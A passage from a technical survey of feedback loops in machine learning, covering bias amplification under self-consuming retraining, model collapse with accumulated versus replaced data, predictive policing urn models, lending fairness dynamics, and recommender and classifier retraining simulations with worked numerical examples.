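The bound assumes that the inputs and human labels keep their original distribution, that the calibration error does not grow with the dataset, and that this error stays within δ however skewed the labels become. The proof simplifies the loop by drawing each training set afresh from the current mixture. The bound applies to the average over lineages, so a single lineage can exceed it by chance.

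The requirement about skewed labels is easy to break. Taori and Hashimoto estimate δ from the first model, and they acknowledge that this understates the value the theorem needs. For the tagger at temperature 0.8, the first model overshoots by 3.7 points, so with 20% human data the estimated ceiling is 67 + 3.7/0.2, or about 85%. But the overshoot grows to 5 points as the majority approaches 80%, and the loop settles with 90% of outputs labelled "nurse". Using the largest overshoot gives a valid ceiling of about 92%. Researchers could measure the largest overshoot before running a loop by training models on several deliberately skewed versions of the data.

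### Selection by a judge

A judge can supply a push even when the model has none. Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait, such as a flattering tone. The judge sees two answers at a time, picks the one with the trait in 60% of mixed pairs, and the next model learns only from the winners. Two answers with the trait always yield a winner with the trait, and a mixed pair does so 60% of the time, so

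pₜ₊₁ = pₜ² + 2pₜ(1 − pₜ) × 0.6 = pₜ + 0.2 pₜ(1 − pₜ).

The share of the preferred kind rises from 50% to 55, 60, 65, 69 and 74% in five rounds, and to 89% in ten. So a weak preference that would be hard to notice in any single comparison comes to dominate the output. The share grows fastest when the two kinds are equally common and stops growing when only one remains. Selection alone can't create a trait that the first model never showed.

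*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case. Its motivating example is an image generator that offers four pictures per request. The user enlarges one, and only the enlarged pictures enter a public dataset. In the paper's model, a user picks each picture with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, a number that represents how well the picture matches the user's taste. The 60% judge is the case with two pictures per choice and preference odds of 1.5 to 1.

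Repeated training on the chosen outputs provably converges to the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce, and all other outputs disappear. Choosing among more candidates speeds this up. With the same odds of 1.5, a choice among four raises the share from 50% to 57.5% in the first round, compared with 55% for pairs. With a very large number of candidates, every round multiplies the odds by 1.5, so five rounds raise the share from 50% to 88%. In that limit, t rounds of selection and retraining give the same result as a common form of preference training that penalises departures from the original model, with the weight of the penalty falling as 1/t. Users who share their favourite pictures can therefore train a later model towards their taste without anyone intending it.

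Human data limit this push too. If human answers are evenly split on the trait, the 60% judge's loop settles with 55% of its training data showing the trait when half the data are human, and with 68% when a fifth are. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general bound on how far the loop can depart from the human distribution, but it requires over half of the data to be human when users choose between two outputs, and over three quarters when they choose among four. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the 68% case illustrates.

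The analysis also assumes that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change along with the model, which alters where the loop settles and makes drifting preferences another risk. A little real data may not help much if some of the judges are hostile. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount did not cancel out their choices.

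### Learners with a prior

Bias can change because of the learner itself, as well as because of how people use a model's outputs. In what cognitive scientists call iterated learning, each learner learns from the output of the one before, as children learn language from their parents. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies learners who start with a prior, a set of initial expectations, and update it correctly on the data they see. If every learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probability, the chain converges to the prior, regardless of the starting data.

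Suppose a tagger's prior is 80% nurses, with a weight equal to 5 examples, and the tagger sees 95 tags per generation. The prior then counts for 5% of what it learns. If the starting data are evenly split, the first model moves only from 50% to 51.5%, a shift few researchers would worry about. But the average moves 5% of the remaining distance towards 80% in every generation, reaching 62% after ten generations and 78% after fifty. A lineage that starts at 95% nurses would fall towards 80% in the same way.

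This suggests an easy sandbox test in which some lineages start with the opposite skew. If both sets converge on the same value, the learner or another constant part of the loop determines that value, and the skew of the starting data affects only how the lineages reach it.

Learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis can exaggerate the prior. Jangjoo and colleagues give an exact version of this result for exponential families. With large samples and no outside data, the long-run distribution over parameters is proportional to the square of the prior, provided that this gives a proper distribution. A value that the prior makes twice as probable as another ends up four times as probable. In ordinary statistics, enough data make the prior irrelevant, but the data in a closed loop bring no new information about the world, so the prior's small contribution keeps adding up. Neural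 networks have no explicit prior, but their architecture and training favour some solutions over others. Jangjoo and colleagues suggest that regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) would bring out these built-in biases.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They treat a model that learns from examples as approximately Bayesian and predict that subtle preferences grow as models pass examples to one another, unless a selection step steers the chain elsewhere. This is a strong assumption for real language models, and nobody can write down their priors, so the theory is better at predicting that different starting points will converge than at predicting where they will converge.

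Amplification and collapse can occur separately, since a push can amplify bias without sampling loss, and noise can remove diversity without moving the average. Wang, Wu and colleagues likewise derive conditions for amplification that do not depend on collapse. In the notation used here, bias grows when the average step points in the same direction as the existing bias. The two are not fully separate, however, because a strong push also eliminates whatever it makes less likely.

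### When outcomes respond to predictions

The loops above change only the records, not people's behaviour, but in performative prediction the outcomes change too. Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts a higher default rate, and each percentage point it predicts adds half a point to the true rate. Without any prediction, 10% of borrowers would default. The lender predicts 10% and observes 15%. After retraining it observes 17.5%, then 18.75% after retraining again, and with further rounds the rate settles at 20%.

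For another group, whose underlying rate is 6%, it settles at 12%, so the gap between the groups has doubled from 4 to 8 points. The predictions are now exactly right for both groups, so an audit that compares predictions with observed defaults would show no error. The multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, from the same kind of geometric series that produced δ/h. If every predicted point added 1.2 points instead, the rate would keep rising with each retraining until it hit some outside limit.

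Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, prove a general version. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two constants describe the loss function that training minimises: γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how fast its slope changes. For the lender's squared error they are equal, so the condition reduces to a response below 1. When the condition fails, retraining can cycle or diverge.

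A stable model fits the data it brings about, but as the lender example shows, it may not be good for borrowers. The theorem also requires a loss function with a single minimum and a minimum curvature, which large neural networks don't have. Taori and Hashimoto add that the framework's generality has mostly confined experiments to simple models. Some loops can also settle into more than one state. In urn models of policing, for example, early chance events can have lasting effects on where officers patrol.

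### Accumulation against replacement

The longest argument in this literature is over the effect of discarding or keeping a loop's old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues support their language-model experiments with a proof for linear regression, in which each generation fits a linear model to its predecessor's labels plus new random noise. When new data replace the old, the errors add up, so the nth model has n times the expected squared error of the first. When data accumulate instead, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, and its noise adds 1/i² times the first model's expected squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the expected squared error stays below 1.65 times that of the first model however long the loop runs.

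This argument works because independent errors partly cancel. A steady push doesn't cancel, and its contribution shrinks only as 1/i, so the total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows slowly but without limit. The table compares noise with a steady push when no fresh human data is added. Each entry is a multiple of the first model's value, measured as squared error for noise and as distance from the human data for a push.

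| Training set | Noise, 10th model | Noise, 100th model | Steady push, 10th model | Steady push, 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only, fixed size | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest outputs only, growing size | 2.9 | 5.2 | 10 | 100 |
| All data kept | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

With a push of 2 points, the tenth model is 20 points away from the human data under replacement and 5.9 points away under accumulation. Accumulation only makes amplification much slower, so the finding that it avoids collapse does not establish that it avoids amplification.

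Dohmatob and colleagues, whose regression framework Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended, dispute the accumulation result. They hold that collapse persists unless the synthetic fraction of the data shrinks towards zero. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulation produces a worse final model than real data alone.

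These statements are compatible with the proof because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while their critics compare it with the error that real data would have produced. In the regression example, ten batches of real data would cut the error to roughly a tenth of the first model's, while accumulation leaves it at 1.5 times the first model's, about fifteen times as high. The critics' comparison seems more useful for a company deciding whether to pay for more human data. If the worry is that future models will become useless, the absence of runaway error is reassuring.

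The reassurance also depends on the kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs families of distributions for which a model fits the real data well at first, but has a fixed probability of collapsing as soon as it is refit with an equal amount of synthetic data added. The construction is artificial, but it shows that a model can learn well from real data and still collapse. In another variant, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider realistic, all data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample of them. Error appeared to level off in this case, but nobody had proved that it does when they wrote in 2025.

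Replacement can be safe too if the batches grow fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyzes an estimator with a small systematic error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The estimates stay near the truth if the sample grows faster than the square of the generation number, which means over 100 times the original data by the tenth generation. If the sample grows only slightly faster than the generation number itself, the accumulated noise stays bounded but the accumulated systematic error diverges.

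### How little human data is enough

Recent theoretical estimates of how much outside data is needed range from a single example per generation to a substantial share of the data. The low estimate comes from Jangjoo and colleagues, who show that one outside data point in each generation can prevent a lineage of models from locking in permanently, even when the model-made data are unlimited. In one of their examples, a model of counts, a single outside point prevented collapse but a prior alone did not.

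Preventing lock-in is a modest goal, however. Applied to two kinds of example with a true minority share of 30%, their formula gives a long-run standard deviation of

√[0.3 × 0.7 / (2m + 1)],

where m is the number of outside examples per generation. With one example that is 26 points, and the minority share spends about a fifth of its time below 5%. Keeping the standard deviation to 5 points takes 42 examples per generation. Remarkably, this number does not depend on how many model-made examples accompany them, because a larger batch weakens the noise and the human correction together. Both then act very slowly. With a million model-made examples, the 42 would need tens of thousands of generations to pull a displaced lineage back.

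Limiting the effect of a steady push requires a minimum share of human examples rather than a fixed number. Forty-two human examples among a million make the human share, h, about 0.004%. Dividing a calibration error, δ, of even a hundredth of a point by that share gives a steady excess of over 200 points, so in practice the bias goes to its limit. To keep the excess below some tolerance, the human share has to be at least δ divided by that tolerance. For a 2-point error and a 5-point tolerance, that is 40%. Halving the calibration error would halve the human data required, so better calibration may be the cheaper remedy where human labels are expensive.

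Several other results also set a minimum share of real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that a loop stays within a stable region around its target once the ratio of human to synthetic data passes a threshold. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites error bounds that require a non-negligible portion of real data, and suggests that fresh real data in every generation may be necessary over the long term. These thresholds depend on model properties that researchers can rarely measure directly. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), each successor learns from fixed quotas of fresh real data and its immediate parent's outputs. The method uses measurements on a single generation to estimate the probability that a rare type will be lost within a set number of generations. A sandbox can check this forecast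 by running the remaining generations.

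## Simulated decisions and recommendations

A sandbox for loans, police patrols or film recommendations has to simulate people as well as a model, with rules for who repays, where officers find crime and which film a viewer picks. Those rules often determine the result. In most of these loops, the model's decisions also control which outcomes are recorded.

### Selective labels

A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out that employers likewise see job performance only for the people they hired, and that reoffending data cover only released prisoners.

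When outcomes are missing for the people a model rejects, retraining tends to correct predictions that are too optimistic but not those that are too pessimistic. Suppose a lender breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay, and 80% of a certain group would do so. If its model predicts 60%, the lender refuses the whole group, collects no repayment records and has no reason to change its estimate. If the model instead predicts 80% for a group in which only 60% repay, the lender makes the loans, sees the defaults and corrects the estimate.

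The lender could break the feedback loop by lending to a few refused applicants at random. If a group's true repayment rate is 80%, the observed rate across 50 such loans would be above 70% more than nine times in ten. However, the lender would have to make those loans expecting to lose money on them.

### Patrols and the crimes they find

Police records have a similar gap, because officers discover crimes mainly where they patrol. Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) examined the consequences for PredPol, commercial software that predicts which parts of a city will have the most crime the next day. Its algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Like a model of earthquake aftershocks, it raises the predicted crime rate near each crime for a while.

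Lum and Isaac first needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police. They built a synthetic population with the demographics of Oakland, California, and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and was similar across racial groups. But in police records, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

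Lum and Isaac then ran the PredPol algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This part of the experiment had no feedback loop, since the algorithm only reproduced a bias in its data. To add a loop, they increased recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and included the extra crimes in the data for later predictions. The predicted crime rates in targeted squares and elsewhere then diverged more than they did without the extra crimes.

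PredPol's makers have said that they use neither arrests nor drug offences. Lum replied, in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest. She added that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates, because extra discoveries would make even representative data unrepresentative. This argument is a good defence of the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect still depends on the 20%, which Lum and Isaac chose rather than measured.

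If patrols lead to no extra discoveries, there is no feedback. If patrols deter crime, targeted squares could produce fewer records, and the loop could partly correct itself. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite a field trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests, so a 20% increase may be far too high for some kinds of patrol.

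### A model with two districts

Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem to one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day they draw a ball, send the officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. A district with more recorded crime thus gets more visits, which produce more records.

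Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates, but the records start with six crimes in A and four in B. The long-run share of patrols in A varies between lineages, with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points. If the records start with 600 and 400 crimes, the standard deviation is only 1.5 points, so nearly every lineage stays close to 60%. The patrols do not move systematically towards the correct 50% in either case.

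Unequal crime rates add a steady push. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols in B eventually reaches 100%. This is the best-known result of the model, but "eventually" can be a very long time. On average, A's records grow only as the 10/11th power of B's, so the ratio of A's records to B's shrinks in proportion to

(B's records)^(−1/11).

Ignoring chance, B's share would take about 135,000 patrols to reach even 60% from a start of 100 records each. The theorem correctly predicts where the loop ends, but a police force would change its software long before the loop got there.

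Larger differences between districts and shorter training windows speed this up. In a simulation based on Oakland, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball from the urn with a probability of 1% per day, to imitate PredPol's limited training window. One district had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 new ones a day, and the other had 379 and 2.82. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, that district's share of patrols approached 100%.

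The result changes greatly when residents report crimes too, because reports arrive whether or not an officer is present. Let w be the weight on crimes that officers discover and 1 − w the weight on crimes that residents report. If both kinds follow the true crime rates a and b, the share x of patrols in A settles where it equals A's share of new records:

x = [w x a + (1 − w) a] / [w (x a + (1 − x) b) + (1 − w)(a + b)].

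With crime rates of 10% in A and 30% in B, A should get 25% of the patrols. In the long run, it gets none if officers discover all the recorded crimes, and about 18% if police discoveries and reports from the public have equal weight. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that around 80% of reports come from victims or witnesses and 6% from police on the scene. If discoveries make up 6% of the records, A's share is about 24%, and the loop has almost no effect. This result doesn't apply to drug offences, which usually have no victim who would call the police.

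Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that draws a second ball after the officer discovers a crime and adds the new record only if the two balls differ in colour. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, but A receives 900 of 1,000 patrols. The officer discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps about 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, or about nine from each. Another version keeps every record but divides each district's count by its share of patrols, so 90/0.9 for A and 10/0.1 for B both give 100.

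The correction only filters the input data, so it doesn't require access to the prediction software. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol in 300 simulated one-year runs, the predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio. Without the correction, the predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle around that ratio.

The correction assumes that a visit reveals crime equally well in both districts. If officers stop more people in A and therefore discover twice as many of its crimes per visit, A will end up with twice as many patrols as B even when crime is equal. The correction also can't help a district that officers no longer visit, since there are no discoveries there to reweight.

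### When the reports themselves are uneven

Akpinar and colleagues leave out discovered crimes and train only on crimes that victims report. They based their simulation on a survey that asked roughly 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

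Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then removed the share of crimes that went unreported in each district. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining data and used it to pick 50 one-kilometre squares a day as hot spots. They repeated this 50 times, with 189 days of predictions in each run. The model predicted 20% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported crimes, and 126% in Kennedy, where 28% did. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to count as a hot spot.

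The simulated patrols affect neither crime nor reporting, so this is not a feedback loop, and the bias is fully present in the first model. The bias still matters for repairing feedback loops, because Ensign and colleagues' correction assumes that reports follow the true crime rate. With uneven reporting, the correction would steer patrols towards the wrong ratio.

Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This gave roughly the right number of hot spots per district but not necessarily the right squares, since it raised the prediction for every square in a district by the same factor. The survey also recorded where victims lived, which may not be where the crime took place. Usaquén, the district the model underpredicted most, is one of the city's wealthiest, so the errors did not fall only on poor districts.

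*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) combines crimes reported by residents and crimes discovered by police in one feedback loop. It compares PredPol with the simpler practice PredPol was meant to improve on, mapping where past crimes cluster. The simulation replayed 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore from January 2019. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance between them. Eight versions varied the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether residents reported 40% of crimes or none.

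PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five of the eight versions. But inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight versions with PredPol, in six with maps of the past month's crime, and in three with maps covering a longer history. The ranking could therefore reverse in a longer simulation. Without the crime maps for comparison, researchers would probably have attributed the feedback loop to PredPol, even though ordinary crime maps also produce it.

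The direction of the bias depended on the data. With aggravated assault records, PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes it mostly shifted them towards White ones. In some versions the racial gap seemed to improve, but only because patrols were moving away from the group that started with more of them. A signed measure would have shown this steady movement, which might later open a gap in the opposite direction.

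Semsar and colleagues assume that the city's records contain every crime and that residents report the same share everywhere. The Bogotá survey makes the second assumption doubtful. If reporting rates differ between neighbourhoods, the simulation's results could change as to which neighbourhoods are affected. Every run also replays the same 300 days, so averaging over 20 runs doesn't show what would have happened in a different year.

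### Loans and later credit scores

Simulations of lending often track what happens to borrowers after the decision. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study a bank that lends to two groups based on credit scores. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, and defaulting lowers it. They compare a bank that only maximises profit with banks that must also satisfy a fairness rule. The rule is either demographic parity, which means lending to the same share of each group, or equal opportunity, which means lending to the same share of those in each group who would repay.

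An invented example can show why such rules sometimes hurt the group they are meant to protect. Repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score, and defaulting removes 150. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it wants borrowers whose chance of repaying is at least 80%. In group A, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, another 20% have a 78% chance, and the rest have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

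| Share of group A that gets loans | Average change in A's credit scores | Bank's profit per 100 people in A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +6.0 | 10 |
| 40% | +7.2 | 8 |
| 60% | −2.8 | −22 |

A profit-maximising bank lends to 20% of group A. Suppose it lends to 60% of group B, all of whom have a 90% chance of repaying, and a new rule then requires equal lending rates. If group A makes up half of all applicants, the most profitable common rate is 40%, and A's scores improve by more than they did before the rule. If A makes up only a tenth, the bank would lose too much profit by refusing good borrowers in B, so it lends to 60% of both groups and A's average score falls. The same rule can help or harm a group depending on the group's size.

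Liu and colleagues prove that both fairness rules can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Equal opportunity can even result in fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than profit maximisation. In their model, profit maximisation never lowers a group's average score, but this follows from an assumption that banks are more cautious than borrowers need to be. In the example, the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, while a loan raises a borrower's score on average once that chance passes 75%. The assumption would not hold for a bank that profited from loans likely to end in default, for instance through fees.

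The comparison also assumes that the bank reads everyone's score correctly and that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged on average. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends to them too little, and the fairness rules do harm in fewer cases. Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank accepts a limited loss of profit and chooses the lending rate that raises the group's scores most. That rate would be 40% in the example, but the bank could find it only with an accurate model of how loans affect scores.

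Later methods estimate these effects from data. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that learn from past records and then use the outcomes that follow to estimate the delayed impact. One such method, from *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022), keeps the probability of returning a classifier with an unfair long-term effect below a limit the user sets.

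Liu and colleagues analyse only one round of lending. Google's *ML-fairness-gym* provides components for building simulations that run for many rounds. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) used it in *Fairness is not Static* to study loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention. Their lending simulation showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and still violate it over the whole run.

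This happens when the two groups apply at different times. Suppose a bank approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from both groups in the first year and 90% in the second. Group A has 300 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 100 in the second, while B has 100 and then 300. Over the two years, the bank approves 60% of the creditworthy applicants in A and 80% of those in B. An audit of the combined records would show a 20-point gap, although separate audits of each year would show none.

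These simulations usually assume that people who are refused keep applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues instead let applicants give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how the bank treats their peers. The bank's records can then lose some of the people it misjudged, so the simulation combines selective labels with the withdrawal of a badly served group.

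### FairSense and the search for influential assumptions

If a result depends on uncertain assumptions, researchers can vary them all to see which ones matter. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this before anyone deploys the system. A developer lists the design choices, such as the lending policy, and the unknown features of the environment, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. The tool simulates each combination of values, called a configuration, step by step and records the decisions and the state of the population as a trace.

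Because the environment responds partly at random, FairSense runs each configuration repeatedly. It stops after m traces once

1.96 × s / (mean × √m) < 0.05,

where the mean and the standard deviation s refer to the chosen unfairness score across traces. In other words, the 95% margin of error has to be below 5% of the mean. If s is a tenth of the mean, this takes 16 traces, and if s is half the mean, it takes 385. The rule saves computing time when a loop has a large and regular effect, but a loop with almost no average effect could need an enormous number of runs. Checking after every trace also creates a risk of stopping early because the first few happen to agree.

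The main unfairness score is the largest gap reached during a trace minus the gap at the start. Random fluctuation alone can therefore raise it, and longer traces tend to score higher. Because the score measures how much the gap grows rather than how wide it is, a policy with a wide but stable gap gets a lower unfairness score than one whose gap starts at zero and grows but stays narrower.

To find the influential assumptions, She and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the score from the settings and from pairs of settings. They applied it to three cases:

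- **Lending:** the choice between maximising profit and equal opportunity explained 77% of the variation across configurations, and the profit-maximising policy had the smaller increase in unfairness.
- **Opioid risk scores:** a patient who gets too little pain relief may visit more doctors, which raises the patient's risk score further. The choice of machine-learning method explained 97% of the variation in the gap between men and women.
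- **Policing:** the rate at which police learned of crimes outside hot spots explained 69% of the variation, and the rate inside hot spots explained 5%.

Such percentages depend on the ranges the developer enters. In the policing case, the discovery rate ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 outside hot spots and from 0.8 to 1.0 inside them. If both rates had the same effect per point, the wider range alone would make the outside rate about twice as influential, but it is about fifteen times as influential. A developer therefore has good reason to measure discovery outside hot spots first.

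The search can also skip most configurations. In the lending case, She and colleagues ran 33 of the 768 configurations, chosen so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. This took 6 minutes instead of 2.3 hours and produced a similar ranking.

FairSense does not test its simulations against real systems. It notes that its lending result agrees with that of Liu and colleagues, and its policing result with that of Ensign and colleagues. This is weak support, because FairSense took its simulated environments from the same line of research, including Liu and colleagues' lending model. Agreement between simulations that share assumptions mainly shows that the programs work as intended.

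### Hospital models that prevent what they predict

In medicine, acting on a useful prediction can bias the data used to train the next model. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with a certain set of symptoms would die without extra care. A model flags all 100 as high-risk, doctors save 20 of the 40, and the hospital records 20 deaths. A new model trained on those records estimates the risk at 20%. If the hospital issues warnings only above 30%, similar patients are no longer flagged, and deaths return to 40. The next model will estimate the risk at 40% again, so the warnings can switch on and off with each retraining.

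In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of feedback loop with about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston. They changed some patients' recorded outcomes, as if doctors had acted successfully on a model's warnings, and trained new models on the altered records. After a single retraining, a model that predicts death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors for whom it correctly gives no warning.

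Using one model also worsened the performance of another. When the hospital had already been using a model for acute kidney injury, a new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The simulated feedback loop occurs only if doctors follow the warnings and their treatment works. If they ignore the model, or if treatment makes no difference, the outcomes stay the same and so does the training data. The ranges are wide because no one knows much in advance about how often doctors will follow the warnings or how well the treatment will work. A hospital could reduce the problem by recording each warning and the response to it, so that a later model can distinguish a patient who was never in danger from one whom treatment saved. The later model would still need data on some comparable patients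 who did not receive the treatment.

### Recommenders and their synthetic users

A recommender's rankings affect the clicks it later trains on. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) describes how an early advantage can compound, as an item's first clicks raise its estimated relevance and its future position. If two films are equally good but the higher-ranked one gets 60% of the clicks, a system that ranks by clicks will usually keep it on top. Dividing each film's clicks by the chance that its position attracts a click would remove the difference, much like the correction for patrols.

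*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney et al., 2018) simulates both users and items. Each user has fixed tastes but only partial knowledge of how much they would enjoy an item, and chooses based on that knowledge and the item's position in the recommendations. When the recommender was repeatedly trained on these choices, similar users' choices became more alike than their tastes alone would explain, and the users did not enjoy the items more. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to that of similar users.

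*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury et al., 2020) describes a simulation that started from real film ratings in the MovieLens dataset. In each round, every user received a list of recommended films and picked one, with films near the top more likely to be picked. The researchers added the choice to the user's history and retrained the recommender. Popular films took up a growing share of the recommendations, and the range of recommended films shrank. The effect was generally stronger for women, who were a minority in the data, and the recommendations moved further from their original tastes.

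Both simulations tie a user's choice to the ranking, and in the MovieLens study all new data come from the recommended lists. Real users can also search for a film, hear about it from a friend or decide not to watch anything. Choices made outside the list would act as fresh human data and limit the drift. Clicks can correct a bias too, as in Pagan and colleagues' simulation, so the result depends partly on how often neglected items are still shown.

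Some newer simulators replace the choice formula with a language model that takes a description of a person and a list of items and picks one. Simulated users can then behave in richer ways, such as getting bored or giving a reason for leaving, but the central assumption is harder to see. A language model may favour famous films because they appeared often in its training text. The simulated recommender would then drift towards popular films even if the real audience had no such preference.

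Researchers can test for this problem before they close the feedback loop. They can show the synthetic users randomly ordered lists and compare their choices with those of real people, or replace well-known titles with invented ones while keeping the descriptions. If the synthetic users still prefer famous films when the order is random, and lose that preference when the titles change, the language model is adding its own bias toward famous films. Comparing the whole simulator with results from a live service is a harder test.

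## Classifiers and image generators retrained on their own outputs

When the feedback loop contains only labels or images, researchers don't have to invent rules for how people behave. They can train real classifiers and image generators on archived data and feed the outputs back into training, so only the loop is artificial. The results still vary widely, from almost no drift in 90 generations to a whole group disappearing within ten.

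### Labels that return as training data

Taori and Hashimoto ran their accumulating loop on two image tasks, adding 5,000 examples per round. In the first task, a classifier sorted small pictures into ten classes, and half of the pictures showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models labelled 80% of the new examples, and by 0.3 when they labelled half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively because the training set grew tenfold, so a company that tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

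The drift was small even though the classifier always picked the likeliest class, like the tagger that turned a two-thirds majority of nurses into 100%. One probable reason is that few of the pictures are ambiguous. This type of classifier is about 94% accurate on the original version of the dataset. Taori and Hashimoto give another reason, a conjecture called distributional generalisation, which holds that classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly can behave like samplers. The intuition is that such a classifier gives a new picture the label of the training pictures it most resembles. If two thirds of a set of indistinguishable women have the label "nurse", about two thirds of new women will happen to look most like a woman labelled "nurse", so the proportions stay about the same.

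The drift also stayed small with real photographs, a different network, and ships instead of dogs as the majority. The share of dogs fell over time in two variants where people labelled half of the new examples. One variant started with 20,000 examples instead of 50,000, and the other cut training short. Taori and Hashimoto suggest that the calibration error shrank as the dataset grew, which would have outweighed the effect of feedback.

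The second task used imSitu, a dataset of photographs in which people have labelled the activity and who or what takes part. Bias grew much more than in the first task. For activities where people had labelled 60% to 80% of the subjects as female, the female share rose from 70% in the human labels to 90% with the first model. It reached 97% after 16 rounds when models labelled 80% of the new examples, and ended at 95% when they labelled half. The first training step, before any feedback, therefore accounted for about three quarters of the total increase in the first run and four fifths in the second. The theoretical bound set no useful limit in the second run, because with an initial error of 20 points and people supplying half of the new labels, it allows a female share of up to 110%.

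Bias also grew in the other direction. For activities where people had labelled 20% to 40% of the subjects as female, the final models labelled fewer than 10% as female. An average over all activities could have stayed flat while both stereotypes became stronger.

Human labels did surprisingly little to limit the feedback loop. In the run that ended at 95%, people had labelled 60% of the final training set. If the models' own labels averaged about 93% female, the training set was about 79% female for these activities, and the last model added another 16 points. Better calibration would probably have helped more than additional human labels. But the experiment did not include a model trained on an equally large set of purely human labels. If extra human data would have reduced the first model's overshoot, feedback was responsible for more than the 5 to 7 points estimated by comparison with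 generation zero.

Wyllie and colleagues tested a harsher loop, in which each classifier learned only from the labels its predecessor gave to generated images. To run it for up to 40 generations, they trained three stand-in models, which they call oracles, on real data. One generated images, one supplied the first generation's labels, and one identified each image's group. The simplest task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They coloured each digit red or green to create two artificial groups, and made green digits more common in the class they treated as favourable.

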